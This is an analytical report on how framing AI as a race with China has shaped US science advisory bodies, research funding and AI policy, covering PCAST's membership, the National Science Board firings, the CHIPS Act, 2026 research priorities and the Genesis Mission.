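# Race framings with China in US science advice and AI governance

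## The race framing, and how US science advice works

In July 2025 the Trump administration published a national strategy for artificial intelligence, the *AI Action Plan*. According to its first sentence, the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The administration then compares the contest to the space race, which America won. CNAS, a Washington think tank, reprints this passage with its researchers' comments in *Noteworthy* (2025). The plan's first sentence names no opponent, but in Washington the opponent is nearly always China. Race framing means describing AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side will win.

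Members of both parties now routinely describe AI as a race. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* collects examples from congressional hearings in January 2026. At one hearing, Blake Moore, a Republican congressman from Utah, worried that everybody kept repeating the phrase and asked what strategies lay behind it. A broader question is whether describing AI as a race changes what the government does, or mainly gives officials, legislators and companies reasons for things they already wanted to do.

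### What a frame does

Scholars of political communication usually start from the definition in *Framing* (Entman, 1993), where to frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient in a text, so that the audience leans towards one interpretation. A frame can define a problem, identify its cause, convey a moral judgment and suggest a remedy. Entman's example was American news coverage of foreign civil wars during the Cold War. Reporters treated the civil war as the problem, communist rebels as its cause, atheistic aggression as the moral wrong, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

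The race framing does all four. The problem is that America may lose its lead, and with it the power to set the world's standards. Speakers usually blame the Chinese state's ambition, though they often add a domestic cause such as slow permitting or red tape. The moral judgment sets democratic AI against authoritarian AI. Politicians who agree on the problem, and largely on who is to blame, use the framing to argue for different laws. Roll Call found Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, invoking the race for a bill to let the president waive some environmental rules for mineral refineries. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, invoked it for coal. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, used it to attack the administration for letting China buy certain AI chips.

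A framing effect, in the strict sense, is a change in opinion or decision caused only by how the same facts are described. Entman retells the best-known demonstration, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the programmes were described in terms of lives saved, 72 percent preferred the one that would save 200 people for certain. When they were described in terms of deaths, only 22 percent chose that same programme, now presented as one under which 400 people would die.

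The race framing is much harder to test because it tends to come with factual claims, such as that China wants to get there first or is only months behind. Someone who changes her mind after hearing it may be responding to those claims rather than to the word "race". Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced readers. But a frame can matter because of what it leaves out. Entman observed that before the 1991 Gulf War, American elites argued over whether to fight immediately or try sanctions first, and hardly discussed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Similarly, arguing about how to win a race leaves little room to ask whether the country should be racing at all.

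### Three races under one name

People who speak of the AI race may mean a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a race for markets or a race for military power.

The race to AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, has the most definite finish line. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and the top priority rating in defense procurement for the goods they need. People who think reaching AGI first would settle the race for good usually believe it would give the winner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals lastingly. If it wouldn't, coming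 second would be a setback rather than a catastrophe. Even this finish line is somewhat unclear, because the commission defined AGI, in a single sentence, both as systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain and as systems that surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A country could meet the first definition well before the second.

The race for markets is about technology diffusion, meaning the spread of American chips, models and software abroad. David Sacks, who served as President Trump's AI adviser, described victory as a state in which "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The quotation comes from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which is critical of the race framing and whose author also co-wrote a research paper on it. Victory in this race depends on market share, which a country can lose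 within a few years, so the leader has to keep competing to stay ahead.

The military race has no defined end. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, adopted an AI strategy in a memorandum from its secretary, Pete Hegseth. He told commanders that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that speed wins. He measures success by cycle times and adoption rates, and he wanted the department to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. He also told his staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what its users intend. The memorandum refers to adversaries but does not name China.

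A policy can help the United States in one of these races and hurt it in another. Selling advanced chips to Chinese firms raises the American share of the world market, but it also gives those firms compute, the processing capacity that anyone trying to build AGI needs most. Two officials who both want to beat China can therefore take opposite positions on the sale.

### Four ways a framing can bear on a decision

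Suppose that an official describes AI as a race and then a policy follows. The two may have been connected in any of these ways, or not at all:

- The framing put the issue on the agenda. Officials took up a question they would otherwise have left alone, though the framing did not settle their answer. Hearings, bills and staff should then multiply after the framing spreads, with no comparable burst for similar technologies that nobody describes as a race. The resulting proposals may well point in different directions.
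- The framing changed the choice. Decision-makers picked an option that they would have rejected under another description. For public opinion, researchers can test this by giving random groups different wordings. For real decisions they need records from before the choice, showing which options were open and who moved, and why.
- The framing justified a choice that people had made on other grounds, such as commercial interest, ideology or a trade bargain. The preference should then be older than the argument, private records should give other reasons, and the policy should survive when the facts about China change.
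- The framing made no difference. Governments that never used it, or used it much less, should then have reached the same decision in similar circumstances.

Timing is often the easiest way to tell whether a race argument motivated a decision or justified it afterward. Transformer reports that President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks then said that R1 showed the president had been right. R1 can hardly have caused the revocation, so his remark was a justification. But the wider race framing was already years old and could have shaped the decision.

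Justification and influence are also harder to separate than the list suggests. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America (not to be confused with David Sacks), told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, a sponsor who wants a bill for unrelated reasons may still need the race framing to win the last few votes. The framing would then affect whether the bill passed, even though it played no part in the sponsor's decision to support it. Any test of the framing's influence therefore has to specify whose decision it concerns.

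### Who advises and who decides

Most federal science advisers have no power to make decisions. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president and coordinates research policy across the government, but the agencies hold the research budgets. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of mostly outside experts, writes reports. President Trump appointed the first members of the current council in March 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026).

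The National Science Board has more power. It governs the National Science Foundation (NSF), a leading funder of basic science, and advises the president and Congress. The board approves major funding awards, according to AP's *Trump fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation*. Peterson, an analyst with the American Institute of Physics, says it also shapes NSF's annual budget request to the White House. The president appoints members to staggered six-year terms, which normally prevents a complete turnover. But in April 2026 President Trump dismissed all 22 sitting members at once, according to Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*.

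An adviser who sees AI as a race has to persuade Congress, the president or the Commerce Department to act, because they make the binding decisions. Congress writes the laws and appropriates the money. The president directs the agencies, often by executive order. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs most export controls, which either forbid the sale of listed goods and technology abroad or require a licence for it.

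The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs much of this advice. Congress passed it because advisory committees had multiplied and did much of their work out of public view. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, counted 1,021 committees under the Act in fiscal year 2023, only 3 percent of them created by presidential directive. The Act, now chapter 10 of the U.S. Code's *Title 5* (2024), limits committees to giving advice. It requires their membership to be "fairly balanced" in points of view and bars appointing officials and special interests from improperly influencing their advice. When a presidential committee submits a public report, the president or a delegate has one year to send Congress proposals for action or reasons for inaction. That reply is one place to check whether the committee's advice changed a decision.

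The General Services Administration, which oversees the system, reissued the detailed rules in December 2025. The eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025) requires a committee to file a charter before it meets, give at least seven days' public notice in most cases, open its meetings unless a specific legal exemption applies, and keep detailed minutes. The committee expires after two years unless the president or the agency renews it or a statute sets another term. But the Act has wide gaps, because it does not cover meetings where people give individual rather than collective advice, or where a trade association presents views it already holds. A president can therefore consult the heads of the AI companies one at a time without public notice, minutes or a balance of views.

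Much science advice concerns the split between basic and applied research. Basic research aims to understand something without a particular use in mind, while applied research aims at a practical use. The distinction depends on the purpose at the outset, so the study of prime numbers was basic research even though people built encryption on it centuries later. Economists have argued since about 1960 that companies will underfund basic research because most of the benefit goes to others, which is the standard case for public funding. The race framing does not necessarily lead governments to prefer applied work. In the same chapter where it called for a race to AGI, the USCC recommended federal investment in quantum technology and biotechnology at every stage from basic research to the market.

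### From Sputnik to China's 2017 plan

Modern presidential science advice owes a good deal to an earlier race, with the Soviet Union, which launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Within weeks President Eisenhower appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his full-time science adviser and moved an existing committee of scientists into the White House. The following year Congress created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans and for the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. The race was both a reason for the act and a pretext, since supporters of federal aid to schools had been failing in Congress for years and the word "defense" in the title helped them succeed. The advisory system did not last as long as the spending programmes. President Nixon abolished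 it in 1973, Congress created OSTP in 1976, and the first President Bush set up PCAST in 1990.

China's State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, with the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defense and technology circles reacted at once. Transformer cites a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, in which a defense contractor and a think tank compared the moment to the space race, and Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 warning to the Senate that regulation could leave American firms behind Chinese ones. In 2021 a national commission on AI under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. Talk of a race predates the plan, however. Roll Call notes that Senator Ted Cruz warned a hearing in the autumn of 2016 about ceding AI leadership to China and Russia. CSET, a research center at Georgetown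 University, searched more than 4,000 articles published by Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* between 2012 and 2019 and found that descriptions of AI as a competition peaked, as a share of all AI coverage, in 2015. The count includes rivalry between companies and between countries other than the US and China, so it doesn't show when fear of China in particular began, but it does show that American readers were used to hearing about AI as a contest two years before the plan was published.

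## How the science advisory bodies have changed

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, called for the fivefold rise in Pentagon AI spending and made China central to its advice almost four years before President Trump returned to office. Congress created the commission in the defense authorization act of 2018 and asked it how the United States should advance AI to meet its security and defense needs. Senior members of six congressional committees chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, the secretary of defense chose two and the secretary of commerce chose one.

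Four of the commission's 15 members held senior posts at companies that sell cloud computing, much of it to the government: Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. Schmidt's vice chair, Robert Work, had been deputy secretary of defense. Only one member, José-Marie Griffiths of Dakota State University, led a university. The commission did much of its work in private at first. It began to open its meetings after a privacy group sued and a federal judge ruled in 2020 that the Federal Advisory Committee Act applied to it.

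In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States as the leading AI power within a decade. It wanted the armed forces ready to use AI by 2025. To keep the country at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking, it recommended subsidies for American factories and joint export controls with the Netherlands and Japan on the machines that make advanced chips. It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons.

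The commission also made recommendations that few people now associate with racing China. It wanted Congress to double non-military spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, with much of that going to basic research, and it wanted more green cards for skilled foreigners. The panel was full of technology executives and thought almost entirely about China, but it still recommended more university science rather than applied work alone.

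### Who sits on the president's council

The membership of PCAST, the president's council of science advisers, changed much more abruptly than the subject of the advice. On 25 March 2026 the White House named the council's first 13 members. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) identifies one university scientist among them, the physicist John Martinis of the University of California, Santa Barbara. Almost all the others were current or former chief executives of technology companies, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD and Michael Dell. Catz, who served on Schmidt's commission, is also a member.

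The table compares these appointments with those to two earlier councils. Taylor is the source for both Trump councils. The Biden figures come from *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist*, a *Nature* article reprinted in *Scientific American*. The article doesn't separate chief executives from other members.

| Council | Members counted | University scientists | Others |
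|---|---|---|---|
| First Trump term | 15 | 8 | 2 chief executives; 5 research heads or chief technology officers |
| Biden | 28 | 19 | 9 from industry and government |
| First appointees, March 2026 | 13 | 1 | 7 sitting chief executives; 5 other executives, founders or investors |

University scientists made up slightly more than half of Trump's first council, about two-thirds of Biden's and one-thirteenth of the new one. Sources differ slightly in their counts, but not enough to affect this comparison. For Trump's first council, Scientific American counted seven academics among 13 members, while Taylor counted eight among 15, probably because Taylor included everyone who served at any point. In September 2021, Peterson counted 30 members on Biden's council, including its chairs.

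According to Taylor, the industry members of the Clinton, Bush, Obama and Biden councils, and of Trump's first, were usually chief technology officers or heads of research, who ran laboratories and could judge technical claims. In the new group, only Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman and chief technology officer, has such a title at a large company.

"One scientist" is nonetheless a harsh description of the list. Su, Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard all have doctorates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in electrical engineering, nuclear engineering and plasma physics respectively. Su, Huang and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin belong to the National Academy of Engineering, as the academy noted in *NAE Members Appointed to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). Laura Greene, a physicist who served on Biden's council, told Scientific American that Martinis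 and Su were "outstanding, both in science and technology". The line between science and business is also blurred for Martinis, who ran Google's quantum hardware work until 2020 and then co-founded a quantum computing company.

The council's range of subjects is harder to defend. Its 13 members know a great deal about computing, quantum technology and nuclear power, but they include no working biologist or climate scientist. Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, complained that the omission left the country unprepared for biotechnology, "a race we are already beginning to lose". His case for adding biologists relied on the same race framing that the administration used to justify a council of technology executives.

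Trump could name up to nine more people, because the order that created the council limits it to 24 members, including the two co-chairs, who are not among the 13. Kenny Evans, a science policy specialist at Rice University, gave Scientific American a higher maximum of 11. If all nine were university scientists, the council would have ten university scientists, equal to the fewest on any council since 2001 apart from Trump's own. The White House promised more names "in the near future" but does not appear to have announced any since. In late October 2026 its web page, White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026), still described only the appointment of the "first members".

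### What presidents have asked it to do

President Trump re-created the council by executive order on 23 January 2025, three days after his inauguration. In the opening section of the order, published in the Federal Register as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), he wrote that "global competitors" were racing to exploit AI, quantum computing and biotechnology, and that national security therefore required "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". He did not name China. In a second paragraph, he attacked "ideological dogmas" that, in his account, put group identity above individual achievement and weakened America's competitive edge.

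By contrast, President Biden opened his *Executive Order on President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (White House, 2021) with a policy of basing decisions on "the best available science and data", and he mentioned no competitor.

Below the opening sections the two orders are nearly the same document. Both councils must answer requests for advice, gather ideas from universities, companies, national laboratories and others, and serve as the advisory panels that older laws require for computing and nanotechnology. Both presidents wanted outside members with "diverse perspectives and expertise". But Trump made three changes of substance:

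- Biden listed energy, the environment, public health and racial equity among the council's subjects. Trump left all four out and kept the economy, workers, education and security, along with a general reference to "other topics".
- Biden's science adviser had to share the chair with at least one person from outside government. Trump gave both chairs to White House advisers, one for science and one for AI and cryptocurrency.
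- Under Biden, only the president or the science adviser could ask the council for work. Under Trump, the adviser for AI and cryptocurrency can do so too, as a co-chair.

The framing of a race with China explains only some of these changes. A president preoccupied with technological competition might well promote his AI adviser and lose interest in public health, but the removal of racial equity reflects the paragraph on ideology. Bringing both chairs into the White House makes the council less independent, whatever subject it advises on.

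The administration went further in the fact sheet it issued with the order, *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership*, which said the council would "champion" bold investments in innovation and the removal of bureaucratic barriers. This gives the council a position to promote as well as a subject to advise on. When the members were named, co-chair Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, spoke of what new technologies would mean for American workers and of continued American leadership, while his co-chair David Sacks, then the AI adviser, wrote that the council would make recommendations "to ensure that America leads—and wins" in AI.

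### What the councils have produced

A council's membership does not settle its advice. Trump's first council had a majority of university scientists, but its June 2020 report, *Recommendations for Strengthening American Leadership in Industries of the Future*, set out a programme very close to the applied, competitive one that people now associate with chief executives. It proposed a tenfold rise in federal AI research spending over ten years and new institutes in which universities, companies and government laboratories would carry work from discovery through to products.

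Biden's council also wrote about industrial competition. In 2022 it advised on how to spend the research money in the CHIPS and Science Act, which Congress passed partly to reduce American dependence on Asian chip factories. Its main report on AI, *Supercharging Research* (2024), instead examined how scientists could use AI to design materials, forecast the weather and develop medicines. The council recommended opening more federal data to researchers under safeguards, funding both basic and applied AI research, and setting principles for responsible use. It also wanted the government to build a full-scale National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing and data for researchers who can't afford what the large companies have.

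Schmidt's commission had called for the same resource as a way to keep ahead of China. The Trump White House's 2025 fact sheet lists it among the achievements of the president's first term. The programme has therefore attracted support from people who describe AI as a race and from people who hardly mention one. The race framing was one of several possible reasons to support the proposal, and there is little sign that the proposal depended on it.

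### The report on AI risk

In October 2026 the new council received a request that has little to do with winning. A task force of senior officials, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, held its first official meeting on 15 October and agreed to commission a report on AI risk from PCAST. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, lists its three areas:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
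- biosecurity and "dual-use applications", meaning uses of a technology that can serve both civilian and military or harmful ends
- "model control and accountability", which presumably covers how developers keep their systems in check and who answers for failures.

The task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, said the next day that Sacks would lead a risk study, according to Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). This is almost certainly the same report, since Sacks co-chairs the council. Sacks had already suggested in September that fears of AI harming people were overblown, saying "I think this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

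Officials have given no separate date for the council's report, so its deadline is less clear than some coverage implied. Before the meeting, AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) relayed a newspaper report that the task force would have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. That period began when the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, so it ends on 12 February 2027. The council's report would have to arrive before then to be of much use to the task force. The council would have expired on 23 January 2027, two years after the order that created it, but another order continued it in September 2025, according to notes in the Federal Register (2025).

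There was no public sign of the report by early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) describes voluntary deadlines that the task force had meanwhile agreed with six of the companies, the earliest on 31 December. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) relays a White House account, reported by Bloomberg, that officials discussed no new laws or rules at the October meeting. The request shows that officials who speak of winning can still ask for advice about danger, but they started to act on safety before they had that advice.

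### The National Science Board and the smaller committees

PCAST still exists, but the National Science Board lost all 22 of its sitting appointees on 24 April 2026. Some accounts give a higher number, probably because they include vacant seats. By law the board has 25 seats, 24 for presidential appointees and one for the director of NSF.

Former members said afterwards that the board had been preparing a report on the gap between American and Chinese research funding. The subject fit the board's duties, which include *Science and Engineering Indicators*, a statistical report that the law requires every two years and that has long tracked China's rise in research spending. If the members' account is right, the president removed a body that was about to use the race with China to argue for public funding of science.

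Their account doesn't establish why he did it. Nobody has produced evidence that the White House acted to stop the report, and a president who wanted only that could have ignored it, as presidents often ignore advice. The timing is also weak evidence, because the board is nearly always preparing something on international competition. But the episode does show that making an argument about China didn't protect the board. A White House guided mainly by the race framing would have had good reason to keep a board that was documenting China's gains, or at least to replace its members gradually as their terms ended.

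The government had already closed or merged many less prominent committees. In February 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to identify advisory committees they considered unnecessary. NSF then closed committees of outside scientists that had advised its research directorates, the divisions that fund fields such as biology, engineering and the geosciences. These committees told programme managers where a field was going and what its researchers needed, and gave universities a regular way to object, but they could not award grants.

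The Energy Department, the largest federal funder of the physical sciences, replaced six advisory committees with one. The six covered computing, basic energy sciences, biology and the environment, fusion, high-energy physics and nuclear physics. Some of their work is hard to combine. About once a decade, for instance, the high-energy physics committee oversaw an exercise in which physicists ranked the large projects they wanted, such as particle detectors and telescopes, within a realistic budget. Researchers tended to accept the rankings because their own colleagues had made them. Scientists have since told the American Institute of Physics, which also published Taylor's analysis, that the new, smaller committee may not be equipped to plan the future of their fields.

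The official reason for the closures was to shrink the bureaucracy, which has no obvious connection with China. The closures still matter for the direction of research policy, because the committees that closed were the ones where basic scientists had the most seats. Advice can therefore shift towards industry even if nobody intends it, because the academic channels close while the president's council remains.

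### Conflicts of interest and influence

Critics of the new PCAST worry about its members' financial interests as well as their expertise. Several members run companies whose profits depend on the policies they may discuss. Huang's and Su's companies sell chips that need a government licence for export to China. DeWitte runs a nuclear power company and Mumgaard a fusion company, and the administration wants to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050.

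The risk report is an example of this problem. Of the six companies that agreed to the task force's deadlines, Google, Meta and Nvidia each have a co-founder on the council, while OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have none. Brin, Zuckerberg and Huang may therefore help advise on how closely the government should watch their own companies, and on rules that would also bind their competitors. This could distort the advice even if they act in good faith, because people who have spent years building a product tend to find its risks manageable.

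The law only partly guards against conflicts of interest. Part-time government advisers generally may not take part in specific matters that affect their own finances, but the official who appoints a committee member can waive this rule if the need for the member's services outweighs the conflict. The rule also hardly applies to advice on broad national policy.

Defenders of the council can reply that without industry members it would know little about how AI systems are built. Stanford's *AI Index* attributed nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024 to companies. This is a good argument for including people from industry, but a weaker one for choosing chief executives, since earlier councils got the same knowledge from research heads, who were closer to the technical work. It also does not explain why the council has so few academics when it had room for nine more members.

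Earlier councils also had members with commercial interests. Taylor notes that Su served under Biden and Dell under Bush, and Schmidt sat on Obama's council while he was at Google. But those members were outnumbered by people without such interests. University scientists may have interests too, most obviously in larger research budgets, but a mixed council lets each group challenge the other. That check is much weaker now that 12 of the 13 outside members come from business.

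PCAST only advises, and the president may ignore its recommendations. Its reports are also only partly the members' own work. According to Scientific American, subcommittees do most of the work, and staff at a federally funded research center in Washington largely prepare the text. But the council's advice carries the authority of science, which a company's lobbying doesn't, and Sacks has a direct line to the president's staff.

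The rosters show who holds the seats and which fields and employers they come from, but not whether anyone listened to their advice. Most of these executives could reach the president without a seat, and many technology leaders dined with him at the White House in September 2025, six months before he appointed the council. Evans thinks the influence runs mainly from the president to the membership, which has historically reflected "the president's science and tech priorities". The dates support this view. President Trump wrote of technological dominance in January 2025 and published the *AI Action Plan* that July, but he named no members until the following March, so those policies did not come from this council's advice.

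The council's later influence will be easier to check. If it publishes its risk report, the president must send Congress a response within a year, and anyone can then compare the report's recommendations with what the task force had already agreed with the companies.

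## How research policy turned toward industrial competition

Congress acted on one of the Schmidt commission's main recommendations when it subsidized American chip factories in the CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed on 9 August 2022. The act provided $52.7 billion for the chip industry, including about $39 billion to build and equip factories. Most of the rest was for chip research. Companies could also claim a 25 percent tax credit on what they invested in a plant. Companies that took a grant had to promise not to expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years.

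The act also established in law NSF's Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships, which the agency had opened a few months earlier. NSF's other directorates mostly fund professors who propose their own projects. The new one supports partnerships that turn research into products, and it works from the act's list of key technologies, which includes AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and advanced materials. The idea came from a 2020 bill by Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, which would have given such a directorate $100 billion over five years and renamed the agency the National Science and Technology Foundation. Some scientists feared that the directorate would crowd out basic research. In the final act, Congress kept the agency's name and authorized about $20 billion for the directorate, out of $81 billion for all of NSF.

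Schumer and Young presented their bill from the start as an answer to China. The Senate passed a larger version, the United States Innovation and Competition Act, in June 2021 by 68 votes to 32, but negotiations with the House lasted a year. In July 2022 senior Biden officials privately briefed senators on the danger of relying on Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips and which China claims as its own. Two weeks later the Senate passed a reduced bill by 64 to 33, and the House followed by 243 to 187.

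Supporters had other reasons too, including the chip shortage that had idled American car plants in 2021 and, for several senators, the new factories they expected in their states. The race framing probably helped hold this coalition together, but it did not win over everyone who worried about China. Most House Republicans voted no, after their leaders objected to a separate Democratic deal on climate and taxes. Senator Bernie Sanders, who usually votes with the Democrats, opposed the bill as a handout to profitable companies.

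Industry gained much more from the act than science did. Congress appropriated the factory money in the act itself, so the Commerce Department could spend it. For NSF, Congress mostly just authorized spending, which sets a target that later Congresses can ignore, and they largely have. According to the House Science Committee's hearing paper *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the act authorized $18.9 billion for NSF in fiscal 2027. Congress gave the agency $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026, less than half that amount.

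### The instructions of 2026

In the summer of 2026 the White House issued three documents on what federal research is for. The first, *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios, 2026), was a report to the president from Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP. Its title recalls *Science, the Endless Frontier*, Vannevar Bush's 1945 report arguing for public funding of basic research. The 2026 report calls for agencies to support "a broader range of performers" than universities and to give more money directly to individual researchers. It also calls for the government to "build the industrial muscle" that turns discoveries into technology. For example, federal laboratories would weigh "innovative potential and commercial urgency" alongside scientific merit when deciding who may use their equipment.

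On the same day, 21 July, Kratsios and the budget director, Russell Vought, sent agencies their research priorities for fiscal 2028. *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026) told agencies to "seek to increase the share of foundational research relative to later-stage development". An agency that wants to expand development work substantially has to explain why the work wouldn't happen without federal money. This is close to the standard economic argument for funding basic research, though Kratsios and Vought also count "use-inspired" work as foundational, meaning research that seeks basic understanding with a practical problem in mind.

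The FY2028 research priorities favored physics, chemistry, materials science, computer science, mathematics, engineering and, within the life sciences, basic biology. They also called for agencies to align their research with national missions in AI, quantum computing, fusion, space, robotics and semiconductors. The previous year's list, as summarized in the University of Washington's *Trump Administration Releases FY27 Research Priorities Document* (2025), began with American leadership in critical and emerging technologies, followed by energy dominance.

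The third document, the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), came out on 18 August. The CHIPS and Science Act requires such a strategy. It covers research for the armed forces and homeland defense, and it divides work between government and industry much as the budget memorandum does. Under the strategy, agencies should "complement rather than compete with private sector investment". They should fund basic research that is not profitable enough to attract companies, share the cost of early and middle stages of development with industry, and leave later stages mostly to companies, with the government as a customer.

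All three documents use the language of competition, but the White House was noticeably shy about naming the competitor:

| Document | Usual name for the rival | Where China appears |
|---|---|---|
| July report on reforming research | "competitors" or "rivals" | In a comparison of research spending, and as one of the countries building automated laboratories |
| Fiscal 2028 priorities | "global competitors" | Nowhere |
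| August security strategy | "potential adversaries" | In passages on research security and on investment |

The strategy refers to China in two specific recommendations. Agencies should not fund basic research at companies on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, and the government should restrict American investment that could help China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which private firms contribute to military strength. By contrast, in a statement on a similar strategy during President Trump's first term, the White House press secretary accused "countries like China and Russia" of stealing technology.

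The vaguer wording may reflect an effort to protect trade talks with Beijing, but it did not mean a softer policy. ThePrint reported that on the day the August strategy appeared, the Pentagon told 30 universities, including Harvard and MIT, to review their ties to Chinese campuses and military bodies. Willrich (2026), in *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*, still summarized the document as a warning about losing the technological advantage to China.

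The strategy also says that in some areas "cooperative mutual restraint" can deny rivals an advantage and save American resources, as the bans on biological and chemical weapons have done. This idea fits poorly with an all-out race. The strategy doesn't propose such restraint for AI, where it calls for the United States to lead, partly because artificial general intelligence could bring "fundamentally new opportunities and threats".

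### The Genesis Mission

The administration's largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. President Trump created it by executive order on 24 November 2025 and set a goal of doubling the productivity of American research within a decade. The Energy Department leads it under Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science. The department is an obvious choice because its 17 national laboratories employ about 40,000 people and own many of the country's best supercomputers and scientific instruments.

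The mission centers on the American Science and Security Platform, which will connect those supercomputers and instruments with AI models and federal datasets. One aim is to run experiments in a loop, where an AI model might propose a new material, robots would make and test it, and the model would use the result to choose what to try next. The Lawrence Berkeley laboratory already has an automated facility, the A-Lab, that makes inorganic materials. Kratsios writes that such loops could cut the time it takes to get a new material out of the laboratory and into use from about 20 years to about two.

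AI suits some scientific problems much better than others, and Kratsios looks for ones with a huge number of possible answers, plenty of well-organized data and a clear way to measure progress. Predicting the shapes of proteins had all three, since researchers had decades of measured structures to train models on and a regular competition to test them. In February 2026 the Energy Department published 26 challenges for the mission, covering energy, basic discovery and national security.

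By July more than 15 agencies, including NASA and the departments of Agriculture and Health, were taking part in the Genesis Mission and had together committed over $5 billion. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, counted 278 projects. Smith (2026), in *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*, also reported a $1 billion partnership between the Energy Department and Japan. In October technology companies, including Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, offered AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026).

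Only a small part of the $5 billion is clearly new money. The House Science Committee identifies two relevant appropriations, both from a tax and spending law that Congress passed in July 2025, four months before the mission existed. The law gave the Energy Department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI, and the agency that maintains nuclear weapons $115 million for AI in national security. Together they come to $265 million, or about 5 percent of the total, if they count toward it at all.

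Much of the rest of the $5 billion probably comes from budgets that agencies already had. Kratsios and Vought told agencies to "treat support for the Genesis Mission as a central R&D priority" but promised no extra money for it. On 22 July Kratsios told Congress that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). If the total falls while Genesis grows, other research has to shrink. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) says that Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission. He could be right in a narrow sense, because a fusion laboratory that starts using AI on its existing grant may count as a Genesis project without losing any funding. But in that case, part of the $5 billion is existing spending counted under Genesis.

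### What the White House asked for and what Congress paid

The White House's budget requests are hard to reconcile with its talk of a golden age. For fiscal 2027 it asked Congress to cut NSF by almost 55 percent. The House Science Committee's figures, in millions of dollars, also show large cuts at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards for industry:

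| | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | Change from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, total | 9,060 | 8,750 | 3,963 | −55% |
| NSF research and education | 8,349 | 8,115 | 3,410 | −58% |
| NIST, total | 1,157 | 1,847 | 854 | −54% |
| NIST centers that help small manufacturers | 175 | 175 | 0 | −100% |

NSF expects it would fund 7 percent of the proposals it receives under this budget, down from 18 percent. Already in 2021, its director told Congress that the agency could afford to fund only half of the proposals that deserved support.

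Congress had rejected a similar request the year before. In January 2026 it cut NSF's budget by only about 3 percent, to $8.75 billion. But an administration can reduce research without waiting for Congress. In 2025 NSF froze or cancelled more than 1,500 grants worth over $1 billion and lost around a third of its staff, according to *Trump eliminates NSF advisory board* (Harvey, 2026).

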